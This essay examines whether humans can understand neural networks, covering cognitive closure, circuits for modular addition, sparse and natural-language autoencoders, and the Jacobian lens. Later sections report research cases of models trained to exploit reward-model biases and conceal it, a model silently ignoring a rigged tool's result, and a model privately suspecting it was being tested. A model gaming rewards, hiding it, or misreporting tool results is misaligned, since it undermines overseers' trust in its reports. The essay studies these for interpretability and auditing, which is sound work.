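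He also points out that internal representations are only one part of a machine learning system. People choose the data, for instance, and decide whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. Knowing about these choices helps in much the same way as other explanations based on training, but it doesn't make the filter's nine weights any easier to understand.

### Whether some concepts are beyond human minds

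Alvarado and Humphreys's question about what is permanently unknowable has a history in the philosophy of mind. McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats cannot, and people things that monkeys cannot. McGinn argues that people are cognitively closed to whatever links the brain with consciousness, although he thinks the link is entirely natural. On his view, the link is what Noam Chomsky calls a "mystery", which human minds cannot solve, rather than a "problem", which they can solve in principle.

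McGinn's reasons do not carry over well to neural networks. According to Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, he conjectures that human minds make sense of things by breaking them down into simple elements that combine according to laws. He thinks that consciousness resists this treatment. But a network consists of simple units, and a short rule gives the activation of each one, so it is the kind of thing he believes human minds can handle. A network might still respond to some property of the *world* that people cannot conceive. That would be harder to rule out, but also hard to establish, because closure has to hold in principle, and researchers' failure so far to interpret a state does not show that it does.

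Vlerick and Boudry object to McGinn's own argument by distinguishing *representational closure*, the inability to produce a true theory of something, from *psychological closure*, the inability to grasp the true theory intuitively. McGinn concludes that people can't reach the true theory from how bewildering it is to think about consciousness and the brain, but this bewilderment is evidence of psychological closure at most. Vlerick and Boudry reply that people might have the true theory and be unable to grasp it intuitively.

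SmartCredit, the network that gave Lucie a credit score of 550, is a fairly clear example of a network that people can represent without understanding. The bank has its weights and the rules for using them, which together are a true and complete theory of how it works, yet neither Lucie nor the bank can make sense of it. If explanatory understanding requires grasping an explanation as well as having one, Vlerick and Boudry's reply shows that people can know how a network works but not that they can understand it.

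However, people can fail to grasp a theory in more than one way. Many physicists find quantum mechanics bewildering and lack an intuitive picture of it, but they can work out what would happen in an experiment if they changed the apparatus. Lucie also lacks an intuitive picture, but unlike these physicists, she can't do this kind of reasoning, which most philosophers require for explanatory understanding.

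Diana Pérez finds McGinn's arguments inconclusive, especially those based on the idea that the mind consists of separate modules. *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) defends him against objections from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel.

### Diagrams, notation and computers

People seldom rely on an unaided mind, whatever its limits. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book, Dennett (1991) says that computer simulations have "expanded and disciplined our imaginations" and so enlarged the range of models that scientists can investigate.

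The limit Halford found matters much less when people can write things down. With a pencil, someone can check a graph for a five-way interaction by subtracting the 32 bars in pairs to get 16 differences, then subtracting those in pairs, and so on until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions, but she never has to think about more than two numbers at once. If the last number is not 0, there is a five-way interaction.

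William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, in *Explanation: A Mechanist Alternative* (2005), argue that diagrams are often better than sentences for explaining biological mechanisms. A diagram can show where the parts are and how they connect, so a reader doesn't have to hold the whole arrangement in mind while thinking about one part. She can imagine how the parts work for a few steps. When the mechanism is too complicated for this, scientists build a computer model.

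If the computer does most of the analysis, it is reasonable to ask who understands the result. Ronald Giere treats scientists and their instruments as a single system that carries out a cognitive task, but in *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* (2007) he argues that only the people in such a system know anything. In his example, a telescope and its computers help produce knowledge of a galaxy without knowing anything themselves. One could similarly argue that only the people understand the result.

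Whether a person can understand a network through a tool may depend on what the tool gives them. Suppose the bank lets Lucie use a copy of SmartCredit. She types in a higher income and gets a score of 560, then types in a lower debt and gets 640. She can now find out what score she would have received in any case she likes, which sounds like the ability that many philosophers require for understanding. But she has to run the program every time, and one score gives her no idea what the next will be.

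Suppose another program analyses SmartCredit's hidden layers and draws a graph showing that the score depends mainly on the ratio of Lucie's debt to her income. Lucie could not have made the graph herself or checked it by hand, but she can see from it that doubling both her debt and her income would change her score very little. In the first case she has only a quick way of getting answers. Here the understanding seems to be hers, since she does the reasoning, even though a machine found the relationship she reasons from.

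In an intermediate case, an engineer might be able to follow each of a hundred graphs but need a computer to tell her which one applies. It is more useful to ask what she can work out for herself, and that question has a definite answer. Whether we say that she understands the network or that she and the computer do together doesn't seem very important.

### Understanding as compression

Tools can help a great deal if there is something simple for them to find. Daniel Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), holds roughly that a person understands something to the extent that she can generate a lot of useful information about it from a compact representation. On this account, someone who knows that the musk deer network flags hoofed animals that do not swim understands more than someone who has memorised which of the eight kinds of animal it flags, because she can produce the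 same eight facts from one rule.

Compressing a network's weights is not enough for understanding it. A computer can compress SmartCredit's weights into a zip file and later recover every one of them, but Lucie can't get anything out of the file in her head, and if the computer unzips it for her, she is back to the original list. Wilkenfeld's account doesn't count the zip file as understanding because the *person* has to generate the information, and it has to be useful to her. Nor does it count the short program that trains a network, since nobody can get the activations from that without running it.

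A network's states may also have no short description. Most lists of numbers have none, and a counting argument proves it. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n binary digits, but only 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 strings that are more than ten digits shorter. Two strings cannot share a description, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a description that saves more than ten digits, even when the strings are a million digits long.

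Training adjusts a network's weights to a task that usually has some order in it, so the trained weights are not a random string. But training starts from random weights, and traces of them may remain. The exact activations could then be nearly impossible to compress, even if the part that affects the output has a simple description. Researchers have to check case by case whether such a description exists.

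### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

A well-known success comes from a small network that learned addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. On this clock, 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 − 113 = 7. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in today's language models. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to add the other pairs correctly too.

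Nobody needs to look inside the network to describe *what* it does, since "addition modulo 113" already covers every case. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know how its internal states produced the answers. They found that it had placed the numbers around a circle. For some whole number k, called a frequency, it represented a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, which it spread over many units. It then used these to rotate one number's angle by the other's, following the rule that students learn in trigonometry:

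cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Finally, the network gave every possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

A cosine has a maximum of 1, which it reaches when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 100 + 20, the answer c = 7 makes a + b − c equal to 113, so the angle is k turns and the score is 1. Since 113 is prime, every other answer from 0 to 112 scores less than 1 for any k from 1 to 112.

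With only one frequency, the margin can be very small. If k = 1, the wrong answer 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore added up the scores from several frequencies. In this table, 1 and 50 are frequencies chosen to illustrate the idea, not the ones that the network used:

| Answer to 100 + 20 | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 50 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.935 | 0.06 |
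| 16 | 0.877 | 0.994 | 1.87 |

The second frequency rules out 8 but leaves 16 hard to distinguish from the right answer, and more frequencies would separate the two further. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed relied on five frequencies. It still gave the right answers when they removed everything except those frequencies from its activations, but failed when they removed the five frequencies.

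The formula depends on a, b and c only through a + b − c, so it is well within the limits that Halford found. A person who understands it can explain why the network outputs 7 and why the network would do worse without some of its frequencies. She represents the network's states as angles on a few circles and doesn't need to know what any one unit is doing.

Later research showed that the explanation does not cover every network that learns the task. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found that networks with a slightly different design can use another method, which works with the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The score then has an extra factor:

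|cos(πk(a − b)/113)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For 100 + 20 with k = 1, the extra factor is 0.61. For 100 + 43, where the numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, it is only 0.01, so this frequency contributes almost nothing and the network has to rely on other frequencies. Both methods give the right answer the highest score, and someone explaining the network who had seen only the circles might well have assumed the wrong method.

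The first explanation also did not fully account for how units with simple activation functions multiply cosines. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) showed that the units in a network of the second kind do this by together approximating the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one thin slice.

These are good explanations of internal states, but the conditions were favourable. The network was tiny, and its task had an exact mathematical description. The researchers also already knew about circles and cosines, so they did not have to invent a concept to describe what they found. It is much less obvious what concept would describe the internal states of a network that recognises sarcasm.

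### When a simple description is hard to find

A short description may exist but be very hard to find. Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that does a particular job. One way to find the smallest group of NETtalk's 80 hidden units that could handle the letter c by itself is to test every possible group. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ groups, so a computer that tested a billion a second would take about 38 million years.

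In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham prove that many versions of circuit discovery cannot be solved much faster, given standard assumptions in computer science. This is true even of ordinary layered networks. Many versions remain hard when the network or the circuit is small in some respect, or when an approximate answer would do. The paper also identifies several less ambitious searches that are feasible and still give useful results.

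The proofs are worst-case results, meaning they show that no fast method can be right about every possible network, including ones nobody would ever train. Finding the shortest route for a delivery van with many stops is also hard in the worst case, yet companies plan good routes every day. Training may produce networks that are easier to analyse than the worst ones, as it did with addition modulo 113. It could also produce difficult ones, and the proofs do not show how often.

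The proofs do give an explainer a reason to be careful. If a quick method finds a circuit of 15 units, she can test whether those units do the job, but she usually can't be sure that a circuit of 6 units wouldn't do it just as well. The proofs cover only how hard a circuit is to find, which may differ from how hard it is for a person to understand. A circuit that took a computer a year to find might be easy to understand.

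Bowman (2023) was more pessimistic, arguing in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that because these models have hundreds of billions of connections, any attempt at a precise explanation of their behaviour is "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand". By his account, no technique in early 2023 could satisfactorily lay out the knowledge, reasoning or goals behind a model's output. Researchers have since developed new techniques, so his survey of the methods is out of date.

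Bowman's argument from the number of connections does not depend on the date, but it isn't conclusive. A large number of parts makes an explanation too complex only if the explanation has to include most of them, and the explanation of radioactive decay includes hardly any of the nuclei. He may still be right about *precise* explanations, if that means accounting for every digit of a model's output. To understand why a model answered one question wrongly, a person may need only the few features that led to the answer, provided someone can find them and say what they are.

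## Turning the activations of large models into features and sentences

To find the few features behind a language model's answer, researchers have to extract them from activations with thousands of components. Examining one unit at a time doesn't work well, partly because large models seem to represent more features than they have units.

### More features than units

Suppose a layer with only two units has to keep track of whether a text is about cooking, football or law. It can give each feature its own direction in activation space:

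- cooking: (1, 0)
- football: (−0.5, 0.87)
- law: (−0.5, −0.87)

The stronger the feature, the further the pattern moves in its direction. A text with the football feature at strength 2 gives (−1, 1.74), and a text with the law feature at the same strength gives (−1, −1.74). Unit 1 is −1 in both cases, so nobody can tell from unit 1 alone which subject the text is about, but they can tell from the whole pattern.

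Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*. It requires fewer units, but it works only when few features are active at once. Hinton and colleagues placed the same condition on distributed codes. For example, a text about all three subjects, each with a strength of 1, gives (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them. The problem is milder in a layer with thousands of units, which has room for a huge number of directions that overlap much less than these three do.

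### Probes and Harding's conditions

The simplest way to make a state small enough for a person to understand is to look for one property with a probe, which usually computes a single score by multiplying each value in the pattern by a weight and adding the results. With the weights (−0.5, 0.87), a football text with a strength of 1 scores about 1, and a cooking or law text scores −0.5. A text about both football and law scores only 0.5. The score keeps only the pattern's position along one direction, and someone has to choose the property and supply labelled examples before training the probe.

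Probes can detect information that a model's words leave out. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses work by Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found that a linear probe trained on a language model's activations could predict whether the model's answers were correct. The confidence that the model expressed in words gave almost no information about whether it was right.

A successful probe establishes only the first of Harding's three conditions for representation, which are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. The third condition separates representing something from merely being caused by it. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a test for misrepresentation in which researchers copy the information about football into the model's activations for a recipe. The model should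 then become more likely to treat the recipe as a text about football.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for features that nobody has specified in advance. It is a small network that takes in an activation pattern x. Its encoder turns x into a list of feature strengths f, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and designers usually fix its length at 1. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

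loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the pattern. The second, the sparsity term, adds a penalty of λ for every unit of feature strength.

The football pattern (−1, 1.74) shows why the penalty is necessary. The strengths (0, 2, 0) rebuild it exactly, but so do (1, 3, 1), because equal amounts of the three features cancel out. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first list and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty also means that the autoencoder tends to understate the strengths of its features. A strength of 1.95 rebuilds the pattern a little less well than a strength of 2, but the sum of its error and penalty is very slightly lower.

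*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a 2024 result in which Templeton and colleagues used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, and identified millions of features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers artificially raised the feature's value, the model turned every conversation to the bridge, even naming it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. This is good evidence that the feature meets all three of Harding's conditions.

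The autoencoder discards whatever its active features don't reconstruct. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, anyone who uses an autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at a time. Using a version that keeps only the strongest features also means assuming that a weak feature is seldom important.

The loss can also favour combinations of features over the features themselves. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for four languages and five subjects. A French text about law activates two of these nine features, each with a strength of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single "French law" direction can rebuild the same pattern with a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. A large enough autoencoder may therefore learn twenty combinations instead of the nine features, and its list would include French law and French cooking but not French. Beckmann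 and Queloz mention related faults, including features that split into narrower ones and features that are only statistical artefacts, though they add that researchers have proposed solutions.

### Naming the features

The autoencoder produces directions without names. Since nobody can study millions of them, researchers often have a language model name them. Researchers give it the texts on which a feature is most active, and it produces a short label, such as "legal language". This is a way to get the labels Prinz wanted for dimensions, but the label leaves out how the feature behaves on other texts and what the network does with it.

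For example, if the texts with the highest values are all contracts, the label may be "contracts" even though the feature is also active in a report of a murder trial. Researchers can catch this mistake by giving the label to another model, asking it to predict the feature's activity on new texts, and comparing the predictions with the real values. But even a label that predicts the activity well does not show what the feature is for. In the network that worked out curvature from shading, "bars and edges" would have been an accurate label for the units that responded best to them, but it would not have shown the units' role in working out curvature.

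### Tracing how features produce an answer

An *attribution graph* shows which features led to a particular answer to a particular prompt. It estimates each feature's contribution by multiplying the feature's strength by the effect of a small change in it. In the musk deer network, where the output total was h₁ − h₂, hidden unit 1 contributed 0.88 for the deer and hidden unit 2 contributed −0.27. These figures are exact because the last step is a subtraction. In a large model, the effect of a small change may be a poor guide to the effect of a large one, so the contributions are estimates.

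Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used such a graph to study a puzzling answer from Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model. They gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the problem, and they influenced its answer more strongly than the feature for 92 from the tool's output.

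Someone who understands this graph knows that the model ignored the tool, and also has reason to expect that the model would be more likely to report the tool's result if the problem were too hard to solve in advance. But the graph covers only one prompt, and it can't show the influence of anything the autoencoder's features missed.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

A person reading an attribution graph still has to combine its features into an account of what happened. Some researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences instead.

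*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle takes one or more activation patterns, the number of the layer they came from and a plain-language question. It adds the patterns to its own activations at positions reserved for them, then writes an answer. Researchers train it on tasks whose answers they already know, such as predicting the words that came just before or after the pattern. The oracle's answer omits any information in the patterns that is irrelevant to the question.

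The oracle may give an answer even if the pattern does not contain one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some simple oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the oracles' scores by about 10 per cent. When they asked one oracle why a model had answered a question about getting past electronic locks as it did, the oracle confidently gave an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. They suspect that the question itself gives an oracle material for inventing an answer. An oracle's stated confidence is also little help in judging its answers, at least for the steered oracles that *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* examines. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree well enough.

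Their main method, the *natural language autoencoder*, does not need a question. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses a pattern and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of text. One language model, the verbaliser, takes in an activation pattern h and writes a description z of less than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). A second, the reconstructor, takes in only the description and tries to produce the original pattern. Training reduces the average of

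‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers divide this average error by the average squared distance of the patterns from their mean, and subtract the result from 1 to get the *fraction of variance explained*. If the patterns are 0.5 from their mean on this measure and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The actual autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions failed to capture 20 to 40 per cent of the variance.

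This formula doesn't require the text to make sense. In early experiments, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text that still allowed better and better reconstructions. To prevent this, the researchers had another version of Claude summarise ordinary texts, and first trained both models on those summaries.

They then tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", descriptions of its state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activation patterns, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they made this difference large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the couplets and the most common endings were "mouse" and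 "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new verses were rather odd.

In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and often before anything in the question had suggested it. This made the researchers suspect that the training data paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. The complete explanation was about training, as Lillicrap and Kording would have recommended, but the internal states helped the researchers decide which part of the training to examine.

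Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the two kinds of autoencoder by having AI agents look for the root of a model's behaviour. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit the biases of reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setup. The sparse autoencoders had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that reward models have biases.

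The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to sparse autoencoders. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents about these biases, but this time neither kind of autoencoder was trained on them. The verbaliser, however, began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on those documents. When agents could search the early training data containing the documents, the search alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

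### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements. The verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 might name a Korean king when the text was about Korean history but did not mention him. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the verbaliser's statements were plausible 64 per cent of the time when they were about the theme of a text, 28 per cent when they were about people or other entities, and 24 per cent when they were about details. A statement counted as plausible if it was true of the text, since nobody has an independent record of what the model was computing.

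The same article reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older model. Claude wrote false summaries related to the texts, and one autoencoder started its training from these. It eventually explained 68 per cent of the variance, almost as much as the 70 per cent explained by an autoencoder that started from ordinary summaries. But 99.3 per cent of the first autoencoder's statements were implausible. Even with ordinary summaries, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the final stage of training.

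Successful reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a description is true. The experimenters suggest that a few accurate parts may account for most of it, especially the last paragraph, which usually quotes the final word of the text correctly. An autoencoder they trained on last paragraphs alone still explained 67 per cent of the variance. False statements might also help reconstruction if they vary with the text in a regular way. The reconstructor could learn which mistakes tend to go with which subjects, but the same mistakes would mislead a human reader.

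Other results are more encouraging. Training quickly removed a useless sentence about destroying Carthage that the experimenters had added to every summary. For the larger models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information probably wasn't hidden in the exact wording. They recommend relying on themes that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words, and checking them by other methods, as they did with the attribution graph for 491. This seems sensible, but they could check the rate of false statements only for claims about the text, and an explainer most wants to rely on claims about the model.

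### The words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take a different approach and look for the parts of a state that the model itself can put into words. Their *Jacobian lens* works in three steps. They first measure how a small change in each component of a pattern h, at one layer, would change the pattern at the final layer, for the current token and later ones. They average these effects over a thousand texts to get a table, J. The averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves the model's general tendency to say certain things. Finally, they multiply a new pattern by J and apply the model's own last step, which turns a final pattern into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

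lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the model's table for converting patterns into scores for tokens, norm rescales the pattern, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated step like this, such swaps changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the matching new one 70 per cent of the time.

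The researchers call the patterns that can be built from a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25, the *J-space*. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, but it had a large effect on reasoning. In a test with 90 prompts, they made a probe for each unspoken step and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. Exchanging the inside parts changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases. Exchanging the outside parts, which carried most of the variance, did so in 28 per cent of cases. That fell to 6 per cent when they kept the relevant part of the J-space fixed.

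Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space with the brain activity that people can describe, such as a plan to go shopping, not the activity that adjusts their posture. The researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

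In another case, the model broke its lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the J-space. Numbers appeared only when a question required the model to report the width or calculate with it.

So anyone relying on the J-space to explain the line breaks would find nothing there. Variance measures how much the activations differ from one moment to the next, and the test with 90 prompts shows that a small part of it can have most of the effect, so they would not necessarily miss 90 per cent of what matters. Still, the model uses information outside the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also bypass it.

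People studying a model may still be able to describe states outside the J-space, even if the model can't report them. Line width, for example, is an ordinary concept, even when the model's representation of it is not in a form the model is ready to put into words. A probe or a sparse autoencoder may find states that the lens leaves out. According to the researchers, the autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly concern grammar and bookkeeping.

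The lens has directions only for single tokens, so the concept of a "prompt injection" (an attempt to slip instructions into a text that a model reads) shows up as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words are related. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. Similarly, Oberauer's participants remembered the words but not their places. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name or something that people have failed to recognise.

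### Whether everything is a linear feature

Most of these methods rely on directions in activation space. There is plenty of evidence that *some* properties correspond to such directions. The *strong feature hypothesis* is the much stronger claim that everything a model does breaks down into these directions, each with a single meaning that people can understand. If it were true, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely.

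Curved structures are hard to reconcile with this. The network that added on a clock with 113 hours placed its numbers around circles, and Joshua Engels and colleagues (2024) found that some language models do the same with the days of the week. If Monday is at 0° and each day is 51.4° further round, Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97) and Saturday is at (−0.22, −0.97). They share a first coordinate, which doesn't stand for anything people have a word for.

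A defender of the hypothesis could say that a circle is still made of two directions, but would have to give up the claim that each direction has a single meaning. Alternatively, a sparse autoencoder might use seven directions, one for each day. Each label would then be clear, but the labels alone would not show that Sunday is next to Monday, or why the model can get from Saturday to Tuesday by rotating the pattern 154°. The order of the days is in how the seven directions are arranged.

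Dennett raised a more general doubt long before large language models. In his example, a designer says a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This description may be useful and accurate even if no part of the program contains such a rule. The tendency comes from the way the whole program works. A language model could have similar tendencies, and looking for the feature behind each of them would be a mistake.

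Some features may also have meaning only within a calculation. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, then 42 and then 49 at successive layers. The first two numbers appear in neither the question nor the answer. They are easy to interpret because the arithmetic is familiar, but the intermediate results of an unfamiliar method might look like noise. Beckmann and Queloz accept that some features will not match human concepts.

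Together, these points make the strong hypothesis unlikely, but they count less against feature-based explanations in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "feature" for any variable that matters to a model's computation, whether or not it is a direction, so a day's position on a circle can be a single feature in their sense. The explanation of the answer 491 needed only a few features, and it can hold even if the rest of the model can't be broken down into features.

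### Features and beliefs

An accurate list of active features may not be enough to specify a thought. The features "even", "number" and "reward" could all be active in a model that represents even numbers as earning a reward, or in one that represents them as losing it. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should try to find a model's *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence toward something that can be true or false. He sets researchers the challenge of "thought logging", or recording the relevant attitudes in an AI system over time.

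Churchland would have thought this was the wrong thing to look for. He has argued since the early 1980s that beliefs and desires belong to a common-sense theory of the mind that is probably false, and that a mature neuroscience will replace it. If knowledge consists of the way a network divides up its activation space, sentences are a poor format for recording it.

One experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offers Chalmers some support. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, though it always gave an odd one when the formula was absent. Its answers didn't mention the reward, but descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, converted the difference between the two versions into a change in the activations,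 and applied it. The model then gave odd numbers more often. The hypothesis that the model expected a reward for even numbers explains its original answers and correctly predicts the effect of the change.

Churchland could reply that the experiment moved a point in activation space, and that the sentence only helped the researchers decide which way to move it. The sentence could help even if nothing in the model had the structure of a sentence, just as "it wants to get its queen out early" can help someone beat a chess program. I think this reply is fair, but someone explaining the model can accept it and still use the sentence.

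A more practical problem for thought logging is that some attitudes come in degrees. The same researchers took fifty random points in each transcript and checked whether any of the descriptions indicated that the model was being tested. In ten of the sixteen evaluations they examined, over 5 per cent of transcripts had such a description. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure for real coding sessions was 4 per cent, and these were conversations about designing tests. But the researchers caution that a figure of 20 per cent would not mean that the model was 20 per cent confident that it was in a test. Such a log could record that the idea had come up, but not how strongly the model believed it.

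## Machine concepts that people lack, and whether they can be taught

Researchers could label the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet because they already knew of the bridge. Other features may not match any concept people have. To describe the network's states in those cases, researchers would first have to learn a new concept, and it is not obvious that they always could.

In a 2023 review, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben examined the common assumption that networks must develop human concepts to perform complex tasks. He concluded that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, and that the evidence suggests they don't store these concepts in single units. He left open whether people could learn the non-human ones.

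### Shared, learnable and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a machine's concepts (C_M) and those of the person interpreting it (C_H) as overlapping sets. The person lacks the concepts in C_M that are outside the overlap. She could learn some of these with effort, a good explanation or a suitable translation. Any that she could never understand, but that still matter to the machine's computation, are *alien concepts*.

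AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without being given any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could still read many human chess concepts from its activations.

It is hard to tell a concept people could learn from an alien one, which they could not. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, surprised observers with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the move came from a general concept that people have yet to understand. If they are right, the concept may be alien, or people may not have found the right explanation yet.

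The strong version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* holds that people can understand everything that matters to how an intelligence behaves, provided that its implicit knowledge falls within a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak version makes the same claim about most of its important behaviour. People may take as long as they need and use memory aids and other tools. The principle requires only that a good explanation exists, so it could be true even if that explanation were extremely hard to find.

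Explanatory Optimism is only the claim that people could learn the concepts they lack, so it allows people and machines to go on having different ones. Some researchers expect something stronger, that all sufficiently large networks will converge on the same concepts, in which case there might be little left to teach.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, don't argue that it is true, and leave the definition of an "explanatory complexity class" to future work. They argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak version, and that a convincing case against it should lead researchers to consider changing direction. Their argument is a good reason to investigate the principle, but it doesn't support the principle's truth.

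The weak version also needs a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained, but the J-space experiments showed that a small share of the variance can have most of the effect. Someone who understood 90 per cent of the variance might therefore have missed the part that mattered most to her question.

### Simulating a network and understanding it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their principle to the universality of computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out the computation of any other machine of its kind, given the right instructions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow the physicist David Deutsch in suggesting that some intelligences may be universal in a similar way, and so able to understand any other intelligence in the same class.

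People can simulate a network by hand, given enough time. SmartCredit, the network that scored Lucie's mortgage application, has 147,456 connections between its ten layers of 128 units. Lucie could do one multiplication for each connection in about 51 days, working eight hours a day and taking ten seconds for each. She would get her score of 550 but still not know whether her income or her address had lowered it.

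Ayonrinde and Jaburi would agree that this is not enough, since they want explanations to be short and illuminating. But then Turing's result gives their principle little support, because a universal machine can run any program without making it shorter or easier to follow. Most strings of digits have no short description, and some possible networks must be like this too, so the "explanatory complexity class" would have to exclude them. If it did so by including only networks that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition and therefore uninformative.

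A more promising approach would define the class by how well a network generalises. A network that does well on cases that weren't in its training data has presumably learned some regularity, which allows a shorter description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the explanation's length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters (the weights and biases), but an explanation could meet this condition and still be too long for anyone to read. If the length grew as the square root of the number of parameters, a model with 10¹² parameters could have an explanation of a million words, which a patient person could read. If it grew as the 0.9th power, the explanation would be about 63 billion words long, and reading it at 250 words a minute without a break would take 480 years.

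### How researchers found concepts in AlphaZero

There is no proof either way, so the best evidence comes from trying to teach people a machine's concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any human. They published a revised account in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

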